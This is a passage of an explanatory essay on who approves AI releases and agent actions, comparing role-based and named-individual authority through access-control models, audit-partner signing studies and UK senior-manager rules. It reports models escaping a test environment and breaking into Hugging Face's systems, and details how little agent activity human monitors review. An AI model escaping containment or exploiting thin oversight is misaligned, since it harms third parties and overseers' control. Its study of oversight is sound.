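# Who Approves: Roles, Named Individuals and Rubber-Stamping in AI Oversight

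## What a human approval is meant to do in AI oversight

Human approval is one of the main ways companies and public bodies try to keep control of artificial intelligence. An AI system, or the team that built it, proposes a step, which takes effect only once an authorised person approves it. The step can be as large as releasing a new model to the public or as small as an AI program running a single command on somebody's computer.

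The parts of an approval are easy to see in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold cannot be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards the release needs. "OpenAI Leadership" then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, oversees the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way after the company's Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, so these details may well have changed.

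An *approval gate* is a point in a process, such as a release, that nobody can pass until an authorised person says yes. Managers may learn a great deal from a report they receive a week after the release, but that report is not a gate, because the release did not wait for their approval. Much of what AI companies describe as human oversight also happens after the fact.

The people at the gate act in a *role*, which is a defined post with stated powers and duties. The person who fills it is its *holder*. A group can also hold a role, and the Safety Advisory Group would still exist if every current member resigned. Authority moves between roles by *delegation*, a recorded grant from one role to another, with limits. For example, a chief executive can delegate by letting a deputy approve releases below a certain level of risk and writing that level down. A deputy who starts signing because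 the chief executive is busy has not been delegated that authority, even if everyone is happy with the results. The AI industry also uses the word more loosely. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". This is a transfer of work, which need not involve a recorded grant of authority or any limit on one.

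The release example separates authority, responsibility and accountability, which people often treat as one thing. *Authority* is the power to decide, which here belongs to Leadership. *Responsibility* is the duty to carry out a piece of work. The Safety Advisory Group is responsible for the recommendation but has no power over the release itself. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Leadership owes this duty first to the board committee.

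The distinction matters most after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed real-world incidents that its models had caused during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The words "if anyone" allow for the possibility that nobody was. A company can be fully accountable for an incident even if it never assigned anyone the task that might have prevented it.

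An approval has two purposes. It gives somebody the chance to refuse a flawed proposal before it causes harm, and it establishes who has to answer for the decision afterwards. The first purpose is the reason for *separation of duties*, the rule that the person who proposes an action may not also approve it, since someone who already wants the release is unlikely to refuse it. An approval can serve the second purpose without serving the first, because a signature on an unread document still identifies the signer. A *rubber stamp* is an approval given without the kind of examination that would have led the approver to refuse a flawed proposal. Its effects can last, because a release approval is usually a *standing approval*, one that stays in force after the decision and possibly after the approver has left.

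### Rare gates and frequent gates

Some gates come up rarely and matter enormously. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, list the decisions they would put in this class. Among them are approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, building further on a particular saved version of a model, and pausing or retiring a model. (An *agent* is an AI program that carries out tasks of many steps on its own.)

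Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They argue that internal deployment should have its own gates because the most advanced systems will be used internally first. They propose a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a dedicated team to do the technical monitoring.

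In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least one other company. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training the models. An approval required only at public release would have come too late. OpenAI later added a mandatory alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, before deploying Astra more widely inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues for structured safety documentation even earlier, before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.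 This is a stated intention for now, and OpenAI is still working on the framework that would make it a rule.

Other gates are for small, routine decisions. A coding agent asks permission to run a command or edit a file. Software in a benefits office recommends refusing a claim, and a caseworker confirms or overturns the refusal. Each decision is minor to the institution, though not to the claimant, and the same person may face the same sort of question many times a day.

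The difference matters because the two kinds of gate fail in different ways. A rare gate depends on one post or a small committee. If the post is vacant, or its holder is away and nobody else has a recorded delegation, the proposal either waits or goes ahead with approval from someone who had no authority to give it. When a launch date is already set, the proposal is more likely to go ahead than to wait.

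Sometimes nobody appears to have the authority to stop a model or withdraw its approval. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. They used public disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe a generic AI developer, then applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to it. They found no person or team on record with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw that approval. If nobody can withdraw it, a temporary approval is in effect a standing one. The finding covers only the public record, so someone inside each company may have these powers undisclosed.

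Even an approver with real authority can face strong pressure not to refuse. OpenAI's essay of November 30, as reported in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real disadvantage against competitors, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The pause shows that a company can resist this pressure, but others think companies usually give in. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", an allegation no court has yet tested. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes David Robinson, who led the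 writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch and resigned in October 2026. Robinson holds that the companies are not nearly careful enough and that one has to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", to culture. He had just quit in protest, so he is not a neutral observer, but he knew the paperwork of a launch about as well as anyone.

A frequent approval gate can fail even when the approver is present, has full authority and faces no pressure from a manager, because they may still be unable to keep up. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping it and passing the review on to more AI agents. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of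 the time, waiting for human input, which makes careful review an obvious target for anyone who wants the work to go faster.

The largest AI projects produce more text than a person could read. For its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, an open problem in mathematics, OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through them. Investigators face the same problem. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how a three-person team from METR, a research nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face attack with heavy help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in it. Analysis by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.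 The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but said they were not confident they would have caught one.

If an approval role is vacant, anyone who looks for the approver will notice. It is harder to notice that an approver gets too many requests to review properly, because the log is still complete and orderly, and every approval in it comes from an authorised person.

### What people still review and decide in late 2026

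The Apollo report is the fullest public account of how much human checking remains inside the AI companies. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour and is one of four outside evaluators with which OpenAI has signed access agreements, so it knows the field well but also works with a company it writes about. Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents, and they follow it through doing the research, reviewing it and making the decisions.

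As AI agents take on more of the work, approval makes up more of what is left for people to do. Claude already writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve the output.

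Pistillo and colleagues report that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. They read OpenAI's account of how it monitors its internal coding agents as implying that between 0.001% and 0.01% of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) were sent to people for review.

The Anthropic half takes more arithmetic because the company does not publish how many transcripts its agents produce. It does report that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them. That is 0.0001% of the lower total and 0.00005% of the higher one, at least a hundred times less than the 0.01% in the headline. Even among flagged transcripts, people read only about one in 2,000.

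This evidence is limited to what the two companies chose to report about themselves. Anthropic's data covers only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI's dates from March 2026 and concerns coding agents. The order of magnitude is probably right, since the Oxford and SaferAI researchers, working from earlier disclosures, estimated that Anthropic's staff reviewed about thirty summaries a week.

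The wording needs more care than the number. In their executive summary Pistillo and colleagues drop "dedicated" and "safety" and write that human personnel review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, which sounds as if nobody looks at the rest. An engineer who reads an agent's code before merging it doesn't appear in the count at all, and if human code review is a bottleneck at Anthropic, a good deal of such reading must still go on. (How attentive it is remains another matter. Anthropic itself has warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.)

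A tiny percentage doesn't prove that the checking is bad. Fifty transcripts might be enough if the monitors reliably picked the right fifty. However, Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of the human review step, so outsiders can't tell whether the checking is good. Apollo proposes testing this by planting flaws on purpose.

Almost all of this review also happens after the agent has acted, so it is not approval. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal coding agents offline, so a warning can arrive after the code has been added. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge in flags would make the delay much longer. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50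 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks.

People have kept the largest role in decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that consequential go/no-go decisions remain with senior staff and committees, such as chief executives, chief scientists, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the safety and security committees. Their evidence is thinner here than for review. They cite Anthropic's scaling policy of July 2026 and an OpenAI statement from September 2024. Both documents cover who may decide, but they don't record how anyone did. It is also unclear which decisions the companies have promised to reserve for people. Anthropic said in a November filing with the US securities regulator that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", but did not name the decisions.

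Formal authority can go unused for years. Not For Private Gain writes that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, up to halting the release of a model. The word "supposedly" expresses a doubt that an organisation chart cannot resolve. Pistillo and colleagues note more generally that formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision. Assessing any approval gate therefore means finding out both who has the authority to refuse and whether they exercise it.

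## Should authority belong to a role or to a named person?

A company that sets up an approval gate has to specify who may approve proposals, either by role, such as "head of model safety", or by name. The choice makes little difference while the named person stays in that role, but it matters when she leaves and when somebody has to explain why a bad proposal was approved.

### The argument for roles

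Authority to approve should belong to a role, because the need for approval outlasts any one approver. If a company that releases models gives the authority to a named person, it may lapse when she leaves, and then nobody can approve anything. Or it may survive as live access that nobody is using and somebody could misuse. If the authority belongs to a role, the company can decide what qualifications the holder needs, how far her power goes, who stands in for her and whom she answers to. It can decide all this before there is a particular release to argue about.

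Some approvals don't need a permanent role. A board that wants an outside expert to decide whether to retire a particular model can appoint her for that decision alone. But releases, training runs and the small permissions that coding agents ask for need approval repeatedly, so a permanent role suits them better.

The claim about departures is weaker than it looks, because a careful company could replace the leaver's name with a successor's the same day. But someone would have to remember every place the name appears and find a qualified replacement at short notice, and companies tend to be bad at tasks that come up rarely and are nobody's responsibility.

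The strongest part of the argument is its case for deciding things in advance. Suppose the safety team and the product team disagree about a release, and the approver has just left. Whoever picks the new approver probably knows how each candidate would decide, so choosing the person is nearly the same as choosing the answer. If the company decided a year ago who would stand in for the approver, it made that choice without this release in mind.

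Giving authority to a role makes this kind of planning possible, but somebody still has to do it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers pointed out that the power to withdraw a temporary approval was missing. That would be a flaw in the design of the roles, and replacing the roles with names would not fix it.

Defenders of roles also tend to overlook that an approver's successor inherits her authority before doing anything to earn the trust that she had. Colleagues trusted her because of how she had behaved, perhaps because she once refused a launch that the chief executive wanted. The company can require qualifications, but willingness to oppose the chief executive is hard to write into a job description and harder to check at interview.

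The idea that an office is separate from the person in it goes back at least to the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, describes organisations in which rules set each office's duties and powers, and the limits of both. Only qualified people may serve, and they keep written files. An office, once created, "tends to continue in existence and be held by another incumbent". Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, call this an ideal type, a simplified model that no real office matches exactly.

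Weber thought permanent offices of this kind were historically unusual. The rulers of ancient empires and feudal states mostly governed through trusted companions and court servants, whose powers had no precise limits and lasted only as long as the task. A chief executive who asks a trusted colleague to "take a look" at a release before it goes out governs in much the same way. Weber also held that a higher office may not simply take over the business of a lower one. In an AI company that followed this principle, a chief executive who outranked the release approver would still need a rule giving her the power to sign in his place.

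Weber also wrote that offices tend to continue after they have fulfilled their task. An approval post can likewise outlast the risk it was meant to control, with its holder still signing forms after the risk has gone.

### The version that software can enforce

Computer security researchers turned the same idea into rules that a machine can check. In *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), Ferraiolo and Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) objected to relying on systems that let users pass their access on to others as they liked. They pointed out that a hospital doctor may prescribe medicine but has no authority to pass that power to a nurse.

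They proposed tying access to the job. A person can do something on the system only if she is acting in a role, the organisation has authorised her to take that role, and the role allows the action. The organisation can add other conditions. A trainee supervisor, for example, might hold the supervisor's role without some of its usual powers.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, wrote the idea down as a set of mathematical models. The simplest has a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P, which two relations connect:

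- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, is a list of pairs, each of which puts one person in one role.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, is a list of pairs, each of which attaches one permission to one role.

In role-based access control, permissions are assigned to roles, not directly to people. A user can exercise a permission only if they hold a role that includes it. A person can hold several roles, and several people can hold the same role.

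The practical advantage of roles is that they are easier to maintain. If a company has two approvers who can each approve at six gates, and every gate has its own list of names, it has to maintain twelve entries. With a role, it maintains eight: two that assign people to the role and six that assign permissions to it. With ten approvers, it would maintain 16 entries instead of 60. When an approver leaves, an administrator deletes one entry instead of finding and deleting six. Ferraiolo and Kuhn called a role-based policy "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high staff turnover. They were promoting their own proposal, but others evidently found it useful, since NIST lists a US standard for role-based access control that dates from 2004 and was updated in 2012.

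The model also supports separation of duties. An organisation can declare two roles mutually exclusive, so nobody may hold both. If "proposer" and "approver" are exclusive, no user u may have both (u, proposer) and (u, approver) in UA. An administrator can check this from the lists alone, before anyone proposes anything.

This is a blunt rule. At a company where senior engineers build models and also review one another's work, an engineer who had ever proposed a release could not approve anybody else's. Ferraiolo and Kuhn therefore describe a more flexible version, with payments as their example. The same person may start and authorise payments, but she may not authorise a payment that she started. To enforce this, the software must record who started each payment and check the person's identity as well as her role. Separation of duties therefore depends on names, even in a system designed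 to replace lists of names with roles.

It also depends on those names being reliable. Sandhu and colleagues warn that the separation breaks down if one person has two accounts. She could propose under one and approve under the other, and the log would show two people.

The models do not include duties. Sandhu and colleagues considered adding obligations to a role alongside its permissions, but left them out because they thought the subject needed more research. Software of this kind can therefore stop an unauthorized person from approving a release, but it has no rule requiring the approver to read the test results.

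### A resignation on a Friday

Suppose Ruth and Omar are the two approvers in the example above, at an AI company with six gates. Omar has proposed releasing his team's new model on Tuesday. The company does not let anyone approve their own proposals, so the decision is Ruth's. On Friday afternoon, she resigns and leaves.

Suppose first that the company works from lists of names, and Ruth is on all six. The IT department closes her company account that evening, but nobody remembers that two of the gates run on an outside supplier's software with its own login, so she can still approve at both from home. Omar is the only person left on the list for the release gate, and he can't approve his own model. On Monday morning the head of product, who badly wants the launch, asks an administrator to add one of his own staff to that list. The company has never written down what an approver must know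 or whom they may report to, so the administrator has no reason to object. The release goes out on time the next day, approved by the person the head of product chose.

Now suppose the six permissions belong to the post of release approver. Its written terms exclude anyone who reports to the head of product, limit the risk the holder may accept without the chief executive, and make the head of security testing the deputy. On Friday evening an administrator deletes the one entry that links Ruth to the post, and she loses her access at all six gates, provided all six check the same record. On Monday the deputy, Ines, takes over Omar's proposal and may well ask for another week. The head of product can complain, but he had no say in choosing her.

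Most of the difference comes from somebody having named a deputy months earlier. If the company had created the role without naming one, it would still have shut Ruth out on Friday, but it would have had no approver on Monday. The software might not have raised an alarm either, because somebody has to record that Ruth has gone. Sandhu and colleagues note that a rule requiring a minimum number of holders is difficult to implement, and they ask how the system could detect that a holder has disappeared and what it could do about it.

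### When nobody can find the person who decided

The most serious objection to roles is that they can make it harder to work out afterwards who was responsible for a decision. This is already hard when many people contribute to the decision, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. If the record reads "approved by the release committee", an investigator learns which body met, but not who had doubts or whether anyone had read the evaluation.

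Kausar (2026), who advises on AI governance in banking, gives an example in *AI Governance Roles*. A credit committee approves a machine-learning model to help decide who gets a loan. Six departments have worked on the model, and each has done its job properly. The validators have tested it on the population it was trained on, but nobody has asked whether they tested it on the specific groups of borrowers for whom the committee is now approving its use. Kausar presents this as a pattern from practice and names no bank, so readers cannot check the details. The example is still plausible, because asking that question was not any one department's job.

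Kausar proposes naming one person to be accountable for each important system. He suggests asking a company who, by name, will answer if the system causes trouble with regulators tomorrow morning. He thinks the company fails this test if its answer is a committee, a department or "a title without a name attached to it". In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Regulators' Scary Demand on Insurance AI*, Rachel Hor similarly wants every high-stakes AI decision, such as the denial of a claim, to have a named reviewer, "not a team, not a role, not a function". Hor says that regulators already expect this. She lists three sets of rules in support but quotes none of them, so her article is better evidence of what advisers recommend than of what the law requires.

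Read closely, Kausar's position is compatible with giving authority to roles. The accountable owners he lists for each stage of an AI system's life are posts, such as the business sponsor, the data governance lead and the head of independent validation. He wants each post to be held by a known person who is senior enough to make other departments comply.

Hor's advice goes further, but her main example doesn't support it very well. She describes a Dutch government system that flagged 26,000 families as suspected benefit fraudsters, most of whom were innocent. She thinks the government fell because no one could name the human responsible for any specific decision. But she also writes that nobody had given the staff a way to question the system's output. If so, putting a name on each decision would have told the families whom to blame, but the thousands of officials named would still have had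 no way to decide differently.

A single name can also mislead. When US regulators wanted to name the partner in charge of each company audit, accounting firms objected that readers would think one person had done the team's work. Posner reports in *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* that one of the four largest firms suggested also naming some of its leaders, to show that the whole firm took responsibility. The firms had an obvious interest in resisting the rule, but their objection was reasonable. The person who approves an AI release relies on evaluators, security staff and the engineers who wrote the safeguards. If the evaluators missed a dangerous capability, it may be a mistake to start looking for the cause with the person named on the approval.

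Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act looks like a legal version of the same advice. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems will have to assign human oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority. A *natural person* is a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal body. Assigning oversight to "the compliance department" therefore seems insufficient, but the article leaves room for assigning it to a post held by a human being. Somebody also has to decide how much competence and authority the oversight needs, and the terms of a role are a sensible place to record that decision.

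The article does conflict with role-based access control on one point, which is whether an AI can do the overseeing. Sandhu and colleagues define a user as a human being for simplicity, but add that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". Nothing in an access-control system prevents an AI reviewer from holding the approver's role, and its approvals would look as valid as anyone else's, but Article 26(2) would not allow that reviewer to be the overseer.

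### Giving the power to the role and recording the name

Most of the dispute goes away if the role holds the authority and the company records who made each decision. In the example, Monday's entry would show that Ines, head of security testing, postponed the release as deputy release approver, and would include the test results she had at the time. The company could replace her without rewriting any permissions, and an investigator could still identify her as the person who decided two years later.

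People who argue for naming a person often end up tying the name to a role. As a quick test, Rudzicz (2025) says in a university lecture, *Responsible AI by Design*, that if you can't put one name next to an important decision, you have a process but no accountability. Yet in the same lecture he describes the unit of accountability as an "individual role", such as a model's owner. The sample form he shows students includes both, listing the owner as "Dana Lee (Director, Student Success)". The UK's senior managers regime for financial firms likewise ties named individuals to defined senior posts.

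Software can easily log the person and the role together, unless people share a login. In the models of Sandhu and colleagues, each session belongs to a single user from start to finish, and that user activates one or more roles in it.

The combined answer works less well when the holder of the role is a committee. The company can record how each member voted, which is much better than recording only "approved by the committee". But if seven people vote yes and the release goes badly, each of them can say that the other six would have passed it anyway. Making the chair answer for the result gives the investigator one name, but it blames the chair for a decision she may have voted against. Kausar proposes that committees advise and individuals decide. This is simpler, but it gives up the protection of needing several people to agree before something dangerous goes ahead.

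A name in the approval log also doesn't show whether that person could have refused. A junior reviewer whose manager overturns every refusal looks the same in the log as a reviewer with real power. The company might prefer this, since it gets somebody to blame without giving up any control. Checking whether a reviewer has real power requires looking at the terms of the role and at what happened the last time someone used them to refuse.

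A name also doesn't show that anyone looked at the proposal. In the US mortgage "robo-signing" scandal, bank employees signed their own names to stacks of documents they had not read. Deleting Ruth from the role on Friday did not affect her standing approvals.

### Does a name make people more careful?

Supporters of naming usually hope it will make people take more care over their decisions, as well as improve the record. Company auditing is a good place to test this. A senior accountant, called the *engagement partner*, leads each audit. Partners had this authority long before they had to disclose their names, so when a country introduced a naming rule, it changed only whether the public knew who they were.

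The most encouraging result comes from the United Kingdom, where partners had to start signing audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts from before the rule and in its first year. Abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments that can be a sign of managers flattering their results, fell significantly. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, which is another possible sign of flattered results. Auditors qualified their reports more often, meaning they stated reservations about the accounts. Audit fees went up.

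A before-and-after comparison is risky here because the rule arrived during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be nervous. Carcello and Li therefore also compared the British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. They describe those results only as "generally consistent" with better audits. Posner, a lawyer, notes that the study doesn't establish cause and effect.

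The Netherlands, which had no tradition of partners signing, also introduced a signature rule. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues compared several measures of audit quality before and after the change. They also compared Dutch companies with British ones, since Britain had not adopted signatures at the same time. They found no substantial change in audit quality.

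The United States acted later and adopted a weaker rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors there, first asked for comments in 2009 on a rule requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names. Accounting firms said that their partners already cared about their reputations and that signing would expose them to lawsuits. The board eventually compromised by requiring firms, since 31 January 2017, to name the partner on a separate form, which they file up to 35 days after the audit report reaches the securities regulator. The partner still signs the report itself with the firm's name. Board member Steven Harris supported the compromise, though he said in 2015 that for him the point had always been the act of signing, as opposed to "simply being identified in a newly developed form".

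In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the first five months of the US rule. They compared each company's audit with its audit a year earlier and found that several of their measures had improved. They then tested whether the improvement was greater than among companies the rule should not have affected. One comparison group consisted of companies that already identified their audit partners at annual shareholder meetings, and another of companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect.

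Most of the apparent benefit disappeared in comparisons with these groups. Eight of the nine dimensions of audit quality showed no statistically significant effect; the exception was that companies reported bad news faster, relative to good news. Fees rose by about four percent compared with the companies that had already been naming partners, but did not differ significantly from the other group. For the eight null results, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that any effect was no bigger than a third of a standard deviation, which rules out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one.

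Studies disagree in large part because they use different comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a paper by Burke and colleagues, who studied the same early period without a control group. Burke's team found fewer suspicious accruals, faster reports and higher fees, and took this as support for the regulator's case. The changes were probably real, but Cunningham and colleagues' control groups suggest that much of the improvement would have happened without the rule.

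Perhaps five months was too short. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021) covers up to three years on either side of the US rule, and its abstract reports better audits and higher costs. But the body of the paper shows that once the researchers added a control group of British companies, they could no longer find a significant effect. They also counted an increase in restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts, as one sign of improvement. More restatements may mean that auditors had become better at catching old errors, or that there were more errors to catch.

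At first, investors did not seem to care much who had led an audit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms with the names came out.

Dutch partners signed, and Blay and colleagues still found no improvement. That counts against the idea that signing works and being named on a form doesn't, though this idea would fit the British and American results. The distinction would matter for AI approvals, where the software usually fills in the approver's name automatically. Another possible explanation is that US partners were already close to the limit of what accountability can do, as the accounting firms claimed. They faced inspections, personal penalties and lawsuits before anyone published their names. Approvers at an AI company mostly face nothing comparable, so being named might affect them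 more, but audit studies can't settle whether it would.

The audit studies also test something slightly different from the combined answer. Accounting firms always knew which partner had led each audit, and the change let outsiders find out too. A null result is therefore evidence against the value of publishing a name that the organisation has already recorded, but it doesn't show what happens when an organisation starts keeping such a record.

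Experiments on individual auditors give more support to accountability. The regulator based its hopes partly on psychological research, including a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. Cunningham and colleagues cite the review for the idea that accountability depends on *identifiability*, meaning that others can link a result to one person. In a passage Posner reprints, Carcello and Li describe experiments in which auditors who expected to answer for their work put in more effort and thought harder about the evidence. These auditors also judged the risk of fraud more conservatively and were less willing to drop a proposed correction to the accounts.

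Not all of that is an improvement. An approver who fears for her reputation can protect herself by asking for more tests and refusing anything unusual, whether or not it is flawed. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which such pressure made audits more expensive without necessarily making them more effective. Naming can also affect how firms assign work. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a theoretical model in which publishing partners' names helps rival employers identify the good ones. The firm may respond by assigning partners in a way that holds back their careers, even if the audits suffer. The model does not show that real firms do this, but an AI company that published its approvers' names might make its best ones easier to poach.

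Two of the experiments that Carcello and Li describe are especially useful for designing an approval role. Asare and colleagues found in 2000 that accountable auditors did better because they changed the kind of checks they made, not because they made more checks. Tan and Kao found in 1999 that accountability improved performance only among auditors who had both a lot of knowledge and strong problem-solving ability. If the same holds for AI approvals, a company that puts a name on every decision will gain little unless it first defines a role that requires the right expertise and then finds someone who has it.

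## What must happen when an approver leaves

Finding an approver with the right expertise solves the problem only until she leaves. The company then has to decide who can approve proposals the next day, whether the approvals she gave remain valid, who answers for them if they turn out to have been mistakes, and how her successor will learn what she knew.

If approval authority belongs to a role and somebody has named a deputy, it is clear who can approve models after the approver leaves. That was how Ines could take over from Ruth on Monday morning. But suppose Ruth had approved a different model in March, on condition that its developers fix a weakness in its safeguards by the autumn, and customers are still using it when she resigns. Ines can't learn from the definition of the role whether to reconsider that approval, or even that it came with a condition. If the weakness causes harm in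 December, Ruth can say she had already left, and Ines can say she never approved the model. Ruth may also have distrusted one of the test results without writing that down.

Role-based access control doesn't help much here either, because it governs who can approve the next release, and the March model was approved months ago. Banks and government agencies have dealt with all four questions for much longer than AI companies have, and some of their rules would transfer quite easily.

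### How a British bank replaces a senior manager

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied since 2016, and regulators had extended it across the financial sector by 2019. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. Both consulted on reforms in 2025 and published final rules in April 2026. Most of the FCA's rules, set out in its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), took effect on 24 April.

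Under the regime, a *senior management function* is a senior post, such as chief executive, that a person may hold only after a regulator has approved her for it. With its application for approval, the firm submits a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what she will be in charge of. The firm must also divide the regulators' published list of *prescribed responsibilities* among its approved managers, normally giving each responsibility to the most senior person who manages that area. This is close to the combined answer in the previous section, because the duties belong to the post and the regulator knows who holds it.

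If a manager's responsibilities change significantly, the firm must revise her statement immediately. Since April 2026, however, it can send revised statements to the regulator once every six months, and it only has to send the latest version of each, even if it made and reversed a change in between. This saves paperwork, but the regulator may never receive the statement that was in force on the day of a bad decision. An investigator would have to get it from the firm's files.

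Banks, many insurers and the largest of the other firms must also keep a *management responsibilities map*, a single document showing who is responsible for what and who reports to whom. Under the FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of its rulebook, the map must name the people concerned. It should also show that no responsibility has been left without a manager. If several people share a prescribed responsibility, the firm has to explain why. Old versions are part of the firm's records, and some insurers must keep each one for ten years after replacing it. An AI company with a similar archive could work out who had the power to approve releases on a past date, even if it had since reorganised.

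### Temporary cover

A bank can't always find a replacement and get the regulator to approve them before a manager leaves. The 12-week rule therefore lets a firm appoint a stand-in without that approval if the manager's absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen.

The 2026 reform relaxed this rule. Firms previously had 12 weeks to apply for a replacement's approval and receive it. Now, if the departure was unforeseen, they have 12 weeks to submit a complete application, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. The FCA has three months to decide, so a stand-in could serve for almost six months, or longer if the firm challenges a refusal before a tribunal. Most cases should be quicker, as the FCA's latest quarterly figures show that it decided 94.7% of applications within two months. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government proposes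 shortening the deadline to two months.

In one of the FCA's worked examples, a manager leaves and the firm appoints a stand-in. Five weeks later the firm applies for approval of a permanent replacement, but it withdraws the application after two weeks. Two weeks after that it puts forward somebody else, whom the FCA approves eight weeks later. The stand-in has then served for 17 weeks, which the rule allows because the firm submitted the second application in week nine. If it had submitted that application after week 12, it would have had no extension.

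Under other examples, firms can't use the rule to cover for bad planning. If a manager agrees her retirement date a year in advance, the firm can't use the rule when she goes. The same is true if she gives long notice, then falls ill and leaves slightly early, because the firm already knew it would need a replacement. Changing the stand-in doesn't restart the time limit either. If one person covers a planned absence for ten weeks, a second can cover it for only two more.

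Some firms asked the FCA for six months instead of 12 weeks. The PRA received similar requests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). The FCA refused, saying that 12 weeks should usually be enough for a firm that uses its succession plans well. This seems right, because a longer limit would mostly help firms that hadn't made any plans, and an AI company with a vacant approval post would be tempted to leave an "acting" approver there indefinitely.

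The firm must check that the stand-in is fit for the job, although it may take into account that she will only do it for a short time. She now has to follow the conduct rules for senior managers, which include taking reasonable steps to keep her part of the business within the law. But she can't take on the absent manager's prescribed responsibilities unless she is already an approved senior manager at the firm. If she isn't, the firm should give them to somebody who is.

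This means two people may cover for one. An AI company could do something similar by letting a deputy handle ordinary releases while an experienced executive, whom the board has already vetted, decides on the most dangerous ones. The company would have to write down which releases each person decides on, or it would create the gap that the responsibilities map is meant to reveal.

### What the successor needs to know

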